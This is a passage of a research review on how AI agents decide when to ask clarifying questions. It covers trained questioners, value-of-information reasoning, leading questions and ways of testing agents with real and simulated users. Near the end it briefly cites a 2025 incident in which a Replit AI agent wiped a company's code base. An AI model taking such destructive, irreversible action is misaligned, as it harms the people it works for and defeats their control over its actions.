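Vijayvargiya and colleagues also estimated which information mattered most to the coding agent. Error messages and other signs of the failure ranked first, followed by details of how to fix it, but the estimates were too uncertain to settle the order. They used these results to train CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions. Training rewarded questions that the report had not already answered, that were specific to the fault, that the user could answer, and that asked for the most useful kinds of information.

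The researchers tested it on 250 shortened reports, with the same coding agent each time.

| Who wrote the questions | Questions per report | Faults fixed (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 56 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 89 |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 92 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 0 | 104 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41 percent fewer questions. Its lead of three faults could easily be chance. More than a quarter of CLARITI's questions were about errors, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. When a report described stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 first asked about software versions, and later asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program, which few users would know. For another report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked nothing.

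CLARITI saves users effort mainly by asking fewer questions. Most of its questions were still poor by the researchers' own standard. Only 37 percent were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5, so a typical user would get about one question they could usefully answer and two they couldn't.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a version without the reward for answerable questions. It helped fix only 61 faults, hardly more than were fixed with no questions, and they concluded that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the information the coding agent receives. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because GPT-5 Nano's questions were answerable just as rarely, about 34 percent of the time, and they helped fix 74 faults.

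### Training an agent on what its questions achieve

CLARITI learned from rules about what makes a good question, whereas *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on results. The system runs a task repeatedly from the same point in a conversation. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it continues as it normally would. The difference in results shows whether the question helped, and a small companion model learns to predict that difference. After training, the agent asks only when the companion model predicts a benefit.

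This approach rules out questions that would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose. If an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times, asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't help, but asking when they have to arrive could. The comparison also accounts for what the agent can do without asking. As the agent gets better at guessing, some questions stop being worth asking, so the researchers kept updating the companion model during training.

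CLEAT was built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It had the highest average score in all ten settings tested, but its lead over other methods varied. On travel planning, it scored 63.7 percent, compared with 50.5 for the best alternative and 26.7 for the untrained model. On telecom support, it scored 24.9 percent and the best alternative scored 24.2, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

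One test measures separately whether an agent recognizes that a request is incomplete and whether it finds out what is missing. CLEAT correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarification 84 percent of the time, but it recovered only 68 percent of the missing details in its conversations, weighted by importance. On another set of incomplete requests, it settled every missing point in 35 percent of cases, yet 48 percent of its final answers were correct. Some of those answers must have been right without complete information, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent understood everything the user wanted.

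CLEAT selected its questions from lists prepared by a fixed program, and it was trained only with simulated users. This kind of training would be hard with real people, because nobody can have the same conversation several times without remembering the earlier ones.

### People describing symptoms to a chatbot

Real users also decide what to mention before an agent can ask about it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms at home, decide what kind of care they needed, and name conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

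When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. They did worse than people who had used their usual sources, and were no better at choosing the right kind of care.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked and sometimes unprompted, but in the other nine the person apparently never supplied more. Participants had the whole description in front of them, so they had not forgotten the details, but they may not have known which ones mattered. Doctors question patients for this reason instead of waiting for a complete account.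 At least one person held back information on purpose, to test whether the model's suggestions were right.

Some people also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" If the model only answers that question, the person may never mention their other symptoms. The model could ask what else they have noticed before discussing stress.

Better questions would have solved only part of the problem. The models named a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, down from 95 percent when they had the full description. The researchers attribute this drop mainly to information that people left out, and an agent that asked about the missing symptoms might recover much of it. But people often failed to pick out the relevant suggestion, so the share with a relevant condition fell by about the same amount or more between the conversation and the person's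 final answer. The models suggested 2.2 possible conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were correct.

Questions might help at that stage too, since a model with more information about the symptoms could offer fewer and better suggestions. The conversations took place in 2024, so the study can't show how well current models would do this. Replacing the participants with simulated patients would not have revealed the problem, since the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time.

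## How can an agent weigh a question against its costs?

A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the agent does and the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. Decision theorists call that improvement the value of information. It equals the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

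Suppose a user has two appointments on Friday and types "cancel Friday's appointment". The agent is 80 percent sure the user means the dentist. If canceling the right appointment is worth 100 and canceling the wrong one is worth nothing, acting now is worth 80 on average. Asking a question that the user is certain to answer correctly would raise this to 100, so the answer is worth 20. But if the dental clinic would restore a wrongly canceled appointment at once, the wrong choice might be worth 98. Acting now would then be worth 99.6, and the answer would add only 0.4, which is probably less than the trouble of replying.

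A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90 percent sure" would treat two cases alike if the agent were equally unsure in both. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested an agent that asked only when it expected the answer to be worth more than a set cost per question. The tasks included guessing an animal, worth 1 point if correct, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers chose the cost of a question, which a real agent would have to estimate.

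### When software should interrupt

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their e-mail. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It then opened the calendar, asked whether the user wanted it, or did nothing.

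Each option has one value if the user wants the calendar and another if they don't. These values are invented.

| What the program does | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Asks first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The program finds an option's expected value by weighting the two columns by their probabilities. If the chance that the user wants the calendar is 50 percent, opening it is worth 0.5, asking 0.75 and doing nothing 0.6. Asking is best whenever that chance is between 33 and 78 percent. Below that range the program should do nothing, and above it, open the calendar without asking.

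Those limits depend on what the user is doing. If the user is concentrating on other work, the value of an unwanted question might fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and asking would then be best only when the probability is between 50 and 67 percent. Timing matters too. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer messages before they accepted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when a message was longer.

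LookOut could also give a less precise answer. If it couldn't work out which day a message meant, it showed the user the whole week. When a program is uncertain, Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly.

### Questions that only help later

A question can be useful even if its answer doesn't go in the record, because it can help the agent decide what to ask next. Suppose an agent is filling in a medication diary and needs the dose of a new pill. It can first ask, "Do you have the box with you?" If the user says yes, the agent can ask what dose is printed on it. If the agent asks for the dose straight away, a user without the box may guess.

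M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question in the usual way, as the improvement in the best expected outcome, but they trained their model on the result of the whole conversation. The values of the questions add up to the total improvement, because each is measured from where the last one ended. If the diary is worth 50 at first, 50 after the question about the box and 80 after the question about the dose, the two questions are worth 0 and 30. An agent that judged each question alone would never ask about the box, but one rewarded for the total of 30 can learn to ask both. The study did not measure how often its model learned to ask questions like the one about the box.

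The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, ask a simulated user about them. Training rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it included in its final description. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When it could ask no questions, the share was about 14 percent with or without training, so the gain came from better questions rather than from better guesses. When the trained model had to decide for itself when to stop, it usually asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

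The researchers then tested the model with 76 people, who described a photograph and answered questions until they wanted to see the resulting image. With the trained model, the images were closer to the photographs on an automatic measure of similarity.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
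| Seconds | 534 | 440 |

People answered 43 percent fewer questions but read and wrote 37 percent more words, so counting only the questions would overstate how much the burden fell. The participants could also look at the photograph throughout, which let them answer almost any question, while someone with a half-formed idea of what they want could not.

The value of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave agents planning tasks with hidden facts and calculated how much each fact mattered. In one task, an agent had to plan door-to-door rides for two vehicles. A rule that no ride could last more than 25 minutes made no difference to an agent that knew none of the other hidden facts, but for an agent that knew all of them, not knowing the rule could make even the safest plan 14 percent worse than the best one.

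### A rule for one question

The following rule is a simplified illustration, not a published formula. It assumes that a record is either right or wrong.

If the agent doesn't ask, its expected loss is p·L, where p is the chance that its present reading is wrong and L is the loss from a wrong record. If it asks, it pays c, the burden of asking. It also still loses L if the reading was wrong and the question doesn't fix it, or if the reading was right and the question spoils it. With r as the chance of fixing a wrong reading and s as the chance of spoiling a right one, the expected loss is:

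c + p·(1 − r)·L + (1 − p)·s·L

The agent should ask if this is less than p·L, which simplifies to:

p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·s·L

Laboratory survey interviews by Schober and colleagues give realistic values for some of these quantities. In complicated cases, 73 percent of answers were wrong when interviewers used only neutral probes, so p is 0.73. Letting interviewers explain freely cut that error rate by 60 percentage points, so r is about 0.82. In straightforward cases, 2 percent of answers were wrong in interviews done the usual way, so p is 0.02.

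A value of 0.01 for s also seems reasonable. Interviewers gave explanations on 432 questions, and respondents heard something inaccurate and then answered wrongly on only five of them. The remaining values, L = 100 for a wrong record and c = 5 for the burden of a question, are invented. They make a wrong record 20 times as bad as asking a question. Conversational interviews took about 40 seconds longer per question than standardized ones, so these values treat a wrong answer as being as bad as taking about 13 minutes of the respondent's time.

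| | Complicated case | Straightforward case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit, p·r·L | 59.9 | 1.6 |
| Expected cost, c + (1 − p)·s·L | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Net gain from asking | 54.6 | −4.3 |

An agent that can tell the cases apart should ask only in the complicated ones. If it can't, it has to ask everyone or no one. Solving the rule for p gives the point at which asking everyone starts to pay:

p = (c + s·L) / ((r + s)·L) = 6 / 83 ≈ 0.072

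The average p reaches 0.072 when about 7 percent of cases are complicated, since 0.07 × 0.73 + 0.93 × 0.02 is roughly 0.07. This threshold is low, but it depends heavily on the ratio of c to L. If a wrong record were only twice as bad as the burden of a question, p would have to exceed 0.61.

### What a leading question does to the threshold

A leading question spoils more right records, so s is higher. The robbery experiment gives a rough idea of how much higher. Misleading questions on a written form spoiled about 12 percent of the answers that would have been right, judging by the control group's results. The figure was about 29 percent when a chatbot also commented on people's answers.

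| Kind of question | s | Ask everyone if p exceeds | Share of cases that must be complicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate explanation | 0.01 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Slightly suggestive (invented) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 13% |
| Contains a false detail | 0.12 | 0.18 | 23% |
| Same, with the chatbot's comments | 0.29 | 0.31 | 40% |

The last two rows are extreme because the researchers deliberately made those details false. A leading question does less harm when its suggestion happens to be true. But the table keeps r at 0.82, and a question that suggests the wrong answer probably fixes fewer mistakes. If r were 0.4 in the third row, p would have to exceed 0.33.

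A leading question can do harm beyond the time it takes, because it can change what the user says or remembers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that free information can't make an agent's decisions worse on average, roughly because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof doesn't cover leading questions, because it assumes that a question changes only what the agent knows. Even if it takes no time, a question with s = 0.12 makes the record worse on average unless p is above 0.13. Storing the user's first answer reduces this risk, because someone can go back to it, though it can't restore a memory that the question has altered.

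### When to state an assumption

Instead of asking, the agent can write "I've taken 'Friday' to mean this Friday" and carry on. The user then has to do something only if the assumption is wrong. Suppose reading it costs a, the user notices a wrong assumption with probability d, and correcting it costs k. The expected loss is:

a + p·(d·k + (1 − d)·L)

If p = 0.2, a = 1 and k = 5, and the other values are the same as in the survey example, asking a question has an expected loss of 9.4. Stating an assumption has an expected loss of 3.9 if users notice 90 percent of wrong assumptions. If they notice half, the expected loss is 11.5, so asking is better. The two options have equal expected losses when users notice about 61 percent. If nobody can reverse the mistake, stating an assumption has an expected loss of 21, however often users notice.

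Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a method that makes this kind of comparison on ambiguous questions with simulated users. When the agent's first answer ended the conversation, the best version with one small model scored 0.55 out of 1 for correctness and asked an average of 5.6 questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, the method scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections combined. However, the simulated users were designed to correct any answer that missed what they wanted, which makes d close to 1.

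Real people correct wrong guesses less reliably. If the human coders in the NORC experiment were right, people caught at most a fifth of the chatbots' wrong guesses, even though the chatbots had asked them directly. Users with a stake in the result would probably catch more. Corrections may also be incomplete. In 79 sessions that Tang and colleagues ran with 19 people, 43 percent of replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would fix it. The agent then still has to ask a question.

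### When to leave a gap

Asking and assuming both work poorly when the user doesn't know the answer. Suppose a diary has a field for the date a user started taking some pills, and the user only remembers that it was "a while ago". A question has almost no chance of getting the correct date, so it isn't worth even a small cost, and a user who feels obliged to answer may invent a date. If the agent assumes a date instead, the user can't tell whether it is wrong.

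A gap marked "start date unknown" is still a loss, but a nurse who sees it knows to check the pharmacy's records. If that loss is 20 and the agent's guess has an even chance of being wrong, the expected loss from guessing is about 51. The agent often won't know in advance what the user remembers, so it can ask once, make "I don't know" an easy reply, and record that reply as the answer.

### Three requests

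A user writes "the new pills make me feel off" in a diary that a nurse will read. The entry accurately records what the user said, so p is better understood here as the chance that the entry is too vague to use. Suppose p is 70 percent and L is 100.

An open question, "What does 'off' feel like?", might have r = 0.4, s = 0.01 and c = 3, for a net gain of about 25. A list of symptoms that ends with "something else" might have r = 0.7, s = 0.05 and c = 5, for a net gain of about 43. The list has the higher gain on its own, but the total rises to about 52 if the agent asks the open question first and shows the list only to users whose replies are still vague. Most of the users who can describe the feeling themselves then never see the list. That total assumes that the list works as well for people who struggled with the open question as for users in general, which may be optimistic.

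If the same user only wants an earlier check-up, L is close to zero and the question isn't worth asking.

A survey respondent, asked whether they are better or worse off financially than a year ago, says, "Better off, I suppose." The agent could explain the survey's definition. In the Surveys of Consumers experiment, the share of opinion answers that people changed rose by 8.1 percentage points when they were given explanations, but nobody knows how many of the extra changes were corrections.

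If L is 100 and c is 5, explaining is worthwhile only if at least 81 percent of those extra changes were corrections. That is a lot to assume about opinions, so the agent should normally record the answer.

A user asks an agent to delete their old files. The agent is 99 percent sure that this means files nobody has opened for two years. Permanently deleting the wrong files could be a disaster, so let L be 10,000. With r = 0.82, the expected benefit of asking is 82, far more than the 5 lost by interrupting the user.

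But when L is this large, s matters much more than c. If there is a 1 percent chance that the user misreads the question and spoils a correct plan, the expected cost is 104, and asking does more harm than good. If a clearer question cuts that chance to 0.1 percent, the expected cost is 15. The agent should therefore show the user which folders it would delete, with their sizes and last-opened dates. "Shall I go ahead?" is a poor question, because a user who doesn't know what the agent has selected will probably say yes.

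Better still, the agent can make the action reversible. It can move the files to a folder called "To delete", tell the user what it moved, and leave the user to empty the folder. L is then perhaps 20, so the agent doesn't need to ask first. If it can't move the files, it should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI agent from the software company Replit wiped a company's code base.

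### Can an agent estimate the numbers?

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of p, and models can be badly overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's stated confidence with its success rate. The model was overconfident on all five sets of tasks, by an average of between 24 and 66 percentage points. An agent that puts p at 0.05 when it is 0.29 won't ask, and with the survey values it loses about 18 each time. Agents also fail for reasons other than misreading the request, so the confidence gaps don't directly measure errors in p.

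Matsnev therefore had models give a separate score, from 0 to 1, for how incomplete the request was, and ask for clarification if the score reached a threshold. This helped them find incomplete requests, but no single threshold worked best everywhere. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 62 percent of the incomplete requests with a threshold of 0.25, but only 4 percent with a threshold of 0.75. DeepSeek-v3.2 did best on the same tasks at 0.75. A score of 0.5 evidently means different things for different models, so developers can't simply use the score as p.

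Confidence that is accurate on average is not enough to decide when to ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 10 percent of survey cases are complicated. An agent that puts p at 0.09 every time is right on average, and under the rule it asks everyone, for a net gain of 1.6 per case. An agent that can pick out the complicated cases gains 5.5 per case. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that a model may also detect that a request is ambiguous and still not ask.

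Agents also have trouble judging L. Tang and colleagues paired some facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't, such as a different vehicle's return time. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the ones that didn't. On the largest tasks, they showed no real preference for the facts that mattered. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked about 11 questions on most of these tasks but learned only 37 percent of the relevant facts.

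The survey values may not apply to users who want something done. An agent asking what "old files" means has no official definition to explain, but the user may know which files they want to keep, so r could be higher or lower than 0.82. The burden also differs, because a survey respondent has agreed to answer questions, while a user who has handed over a task may be away when the agent asks. A five-second question can then delay the work by hours.

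## How should an agent's questioning be tested?

An agent can misjudge when to ask, so developers need to test its questions on people or cases where they can find out the right answer. They often use measures that are easier to collect, such as answer length, user satisfaction, or the share of vague requests that lead to a question, but all three can improve while the agent's record gets worse.

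### Measures that mislead

A long interview can miss what the person using it needs to know. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), an AI interviewed people for an hour, with either adaptive or fixed follow-ups. A model that had read the transcripts predicted people's value-laden decisions no better than a model that knew nothing about the people. The transcripts did hold some useful information, since they helped a model work out people's personality types.

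Models that grade answers may also favor longer ones. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 cases in which a model's ratings of interview answers differed sharply from people's. In 10 of them, the answer was short, such as "No. Not really", and the model tended to rate it lower than people did. A user with no side effects to report would give that kind of answer.

Satisfaction can rise because people have stopped checking the advice they get. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues randomly assigned 180 people to an assistant that asked two clarifying questions before giving advice or to one that gave advice at once. Each person made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. In two of them, the advice broke a stated requirement. For example, it recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it within a week.

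| | No questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reviewing the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct advice unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty advice unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra satisfaction was deserved, because the assistant used people's replies to tailor its advice. But people accepted more of both the correct and the faulty advice, so they had become less critical rather than better at telling the two apart. They accepted faulty advice 60 percent of the time when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent when it was elsewhere.

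The share of vague reports that an agent asks about is a misleading measure because it ignores questions about clear reports. A test could instead give each agent 100 vague reports and 100 clear ones, and count a decision as correct when the agent asks about a vague report or doesn't ask about a clear one.

| | Asks about vague reports | Asks about clear reports | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
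| Agent A | 85 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |
| Agent B | 75 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 165 of 200 (82.5%) |

Agent A asks more often when a question is needed, but Agent B makes far more correct decisions. An agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score on vague reports but be right only half the time overall.

The share of correct decisions is a flawed measure, partly because it depends on the mix of reports. If only 10 percent were vague, B would be right 88.5 percent of the time, but an agent that never asked anything would be right 90 percent of the time. The measure also counts both kinds of mistake equally. In the table, A catches 10 more vague reports than B and asks 50 more needless questions, so A is the better agent if missing a vague report is more than five times as bad as asking a needless question. In the survey example, a question gained 54.6 in a complicated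 case and lost 4.3 in a straightforward one, a ratio of about 13 to 1, and with those values A would be the better choice despite its lower accuracy. Testers should report the two rates separately, so that a hospital and a shop can weigh the two kinds of mistake for themselves.

### Five ways to test an agent

No single design covers everything a developer needs to know.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
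|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with known answers | Whether questions lead to the right answer | How often such cases arise, or what people forget or hide about their own lives |
| Checks against records | Whether facts about real users are right | Anything nobody recorded, such as how "off" felt |
| Repeat interviews | Whether people's answers are stable | Which answer is right when two differ |
| Random assignment to probing or recording | What difference the questions made | Whether the difference is an improvement, unless there is also a way to check the answers |
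| A null test, in which nothing happened | How often questions produce false reports | How many real events the agent misses |

A developer can test an agent's questioning on scenarios with known answers, as in the survey experiments with floor plans and receipts. *LLMREI* (2025) tested an AI that interviews people about what they need from new software. The researchers had a list of the requirements in each scenario and checked how many the AI had brought out. They checked only a summary of each interview, though, so a requirement that came up in the interview but not in the summary would have counted as missed.

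A scenario can also be too hard to reveal a difference. Before their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of fault on 21 people. Six noticed that the advice broke a requirement, but only one noticed when it got a fact wrong. The researchers dropped the factual errors, because if almost nobody notices a fault, clarifying questions can hardly make people notice it less.

**Checks against records.** A pharmacy's records can confirm which pills a user collected and when, but not whether the user took them. Even a good record may not match the user's view of what happened. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played customers in tau-bench, which tests customer service agents by checking whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. Of the conversations that failed this check, people judged 70.6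 percent successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33 percent unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may sometimes have been too strict, but a customer may also not notice that an agent has changed the wrong order.

Repeat interviews can test whether a user's answers are reliable. A nurse who hasn't seen the diary could phone the user the next day and ask how they felt the evening before. The nurse has to ask about the same evening as the diary entry, because otherwise a real change in symptoms would look like an unreliable answer. Matching answers don't prove accuracy, since the user may have misunderstood the question the same way both times.

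Whenever the agent is about to ask a question, the software can randomly either let it ask or have it record the report as it stands. A nurse who doesn't know which happened can then judge whether the entry is usable. This measures the value of the questions the agent chooses to ask. To find out what it misses, the software must also make it ask about a random sample of the reports it would have left alone. If a question could affect what a user mentions later, it is better to randomize users than individual messages.

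In a true null test, the tester has to control what happened to people. A placebo group doesn't meet this requirement, because people who take a placebo still get headaches. The tester could instead have people spend ten minutes on a booking website that shows an error message to half of them. An agent would then ask them about their visit in one of two ways. The results for this example are invented.

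| Question | Reported an error when there was one | Reported an error when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| "How did it go?" | 40% | 1% |
| "Did you see any error messages?" | 85% | 12% |

The last column shows the null test, in which every report is a false positive. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 real visitors see an error. The open question would produce about 20 true reports and 10 false ones. The direct question would produce about 43 true reports and 114 false ones, so nearly three quarters of its reports would be wrong. An agent that never asked anything would score perfectly on the null test, so half the visitors need to see a real error.

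One third of the advice in the smart lock experiment broke no requirement, so it could have served as a null test. Participants reported a nonexistent fault in only about 1 percent of all cases, but nobody had asked them to look for one. After giving advice that broke no requirement, a tester could ask half of the participants, "Which requirement did the advice break?", and count how many name one.

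### Does the result depend on the questioner?

Results from testing one model with one set of instructions may be a poor guide to another. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) compared five AI interviewers that asked 200 simulated workers about AI in their jobs. One interviewer, StorySage, scored 0.64 out of 1 for covering the planned topics when it ran on Qwen3-30B, and 0.92 on GPT-4.1-mini. The paper's own system, also called SparkMe, covered the most with Qwen3-30B, but three others covered slightly more with GPT-4.1-mini. However, the simulated workers ran on the same model as the interviewers, so the change may partly reflect how the workers answered. A clearer test would change the interviewers' model and the workers' model one at a time.

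A developer can start without users by giving the same 100 first messages to every combination of model and instructions, then comparing which messages lead to a question and what the question is. The developer should run each message several times with each combination, because a model's responses can vary between runs and a tester could mistake that random variation for a difference between models.

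To see how the questions change people's answers, the developer has to assign real users to different versions of the agent at random. Suppose 200 people use each of four versions of the diary agent for a month. The table shows made-up figures for the share of diaries that mention dizziness.

| | Instructions 1 | Instructions 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12% | 21% |
| Model Y | 14% | 22% |

The instructions make an average difference of 8.5 percentage points. The standard error, which is how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is about 2.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The models differ by 1.5 points, which chance could easily produce. The developer should therefore look first at the instructions. Perhaps the second set tells the agent to name symptoms. The developer can't tell from the table whether 13 or 21.5 percent is closer to the truth.

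### Grading the questions themselves

Experiments with users are slow, so researchers also have people or models grade the questions in a transcript. Anugraha and colleagues did both. Seventy workers in seven professions talked either to SparkMe, which simulates several ways a conversation could continue before it chooses a line of questioning, or to a rival system called MimiTalk. A model then graded every question on a five-point scale of "cleanness":

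- A question got 1 if it clearly suggested an answer and the reply raised doubts about whether the person was describing their own experience.
- It got 2 if it suggested a direction but the reply showed no sign of having been influenced.
- Scores of 3 to 5 were for clean questions. The researchers merged them into a single score of 3 because their definitions were so similar.

SparkMe's questions averaged 2.958 out of 3 and MimiTalk's averaged 2.973, so roughly 4 in 100 of SparkMe's questions and 3 in 100 of MimiTalk's lost a point. Only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's got the lowest score.

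These results don't show that the questions were harmless. The scale detects influence only if it is visible in the reply, and when a user who was never dizzy says that the dizziness started on Tuesday, the reply looks normal. The grading model also seems to have applied the scale inconsistently. One of the questions it scored 1 asked how learning to write prompts had changed someone's work, and whether there were challenges or benefits. Anugraha and colleagues themselves describe that question as largely open-ended.

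Five research experts also read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. They rated how well the questions let people give their own account.

| Rated from 1 to 5 | SparkMe | MimiTalk | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left people to give their own account | 3.75 | 4.20 | 0.48 |
| Built on what people had said | 4.00 | 2.95 | 0.12 |
| Drew out useful detail | 3.85 | 2.70 | 0.15 |

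Agreement of 1 would be perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce. The difference in the top row could be due to chance, but some experts said SparkMe's questions were sometimes wordy, in several parts, or framed in a way that could restrict the answer. The model's average scores barely reflected these problems. Because the experts' agreement was low, a single expert's score for a transcript is not very reliable, although all five rated SparkMe higher overall for building on people's answers.

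A model can also check questions for specific mistakes. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) took 30 questions from interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. GPT-4o and a human analyst separately checked each question for each of 14 common mistakes, and they agreed on 81 percent of the 420 judgments.

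Agreement was much worse on the mistake that matters most for an underspecified report, failing to ask for clarification when an answer is unclear. The analyst flagged this mistake in 20 of the 30 cases and GPT-4o in 16, and they agreed on 60 percent of cases. Flagging the same numbers of cases at random would give about 51 percent agreement. These totals imply that GPT-4o caught 12 of the analyst's 20 cases and flagged four others.

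High agreement can also hide missed mistakes when the mistake is rare. The analyst found seven cases in which the interviewer had failed to question a contradiction, and GPT-4o found two of them. They still agreed on 83 percent of cases because most answers contained no contradiction, and a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed with the analyst on 77 percent.

Shen and colleagues had only one analyst, who may also have been wrong, and newer models may do better than GPT-4o. A developer can test a grading model by planting mistakes. For example, they could take 50 neutral questions, add a false detail to half of them, and count how many altered questions the model catches and how many unaltered ones it wrongly flags.

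### Simulated users and real people

A simulated user costs little to run and can repeat the same conversation a hundred times with no memory of earlier runs. But it usually has the full details of the task in its instructions, answers every question and doesn't get tired.

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 models play customers in the same 165 tau-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent. The simulated customers tended to be more cooperative and to give more details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. If a customer gives an order number, a name and a date in the first message, the task doesn't test whether the agent would have asked for them. Real customers may be even less forthcoming than the people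 in this study, who were following instructions to play a role.

Simulated users can make an agent look worse or better than it does with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 tau-bench tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often an agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. On the tasks where the agent had always failed, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people in the United States. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people. Part of the first gap is probably due to chance, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row has often had some bad luck and would do better on another try.

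The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results matched the second group's results less closely. Across all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the user raised the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. In the British study of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues, results with simulated patients were also only weakly related to results with people.

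Real users can also leave. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, where payment records showed who had bought something. A model read each conversation up to a point and wrote the customer's next message. Customers who never bought showed resistance in 25.1 percent of their real messages, but in only 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. When Chen told the model that it could lose interest, the average error shrank, but the model then made the buyers seem too reluctant. A test with simulated users will therefore underestimate the harm done by needless questions, because a real person might give up partway through a list of questions that a simulated one would finish.

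Leading questions are especially hard to test with simulated users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Of the real users who replied, 20.5 percent pushed back after a challenge and 8.2 percent after an endorsement. A GPT-based simulated user pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases. It responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes disputed a claim its own character had made.

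A simulated witness like that might reject a false detail that a real witness would accept, so a leading question would look safer than it is. Other simulated users agree too readily. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that on half of the survey questions it examined, models produced claims that agreed with the question whatever kind of person they were playing. Developers can't assume that the two errors cancel out. In Huang's tests, another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to being challenged more like real people, so developers need to compare each simulated user with real people separately.

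Researchers have made simulated users more realistic, but the simulations still don't fully match people. The method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) raised a simulated user's score on one index of similarity to human behavior from 56.2 to 70.8, while people scored 88.0. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to a model's instructions, its overall similarity to people fell.

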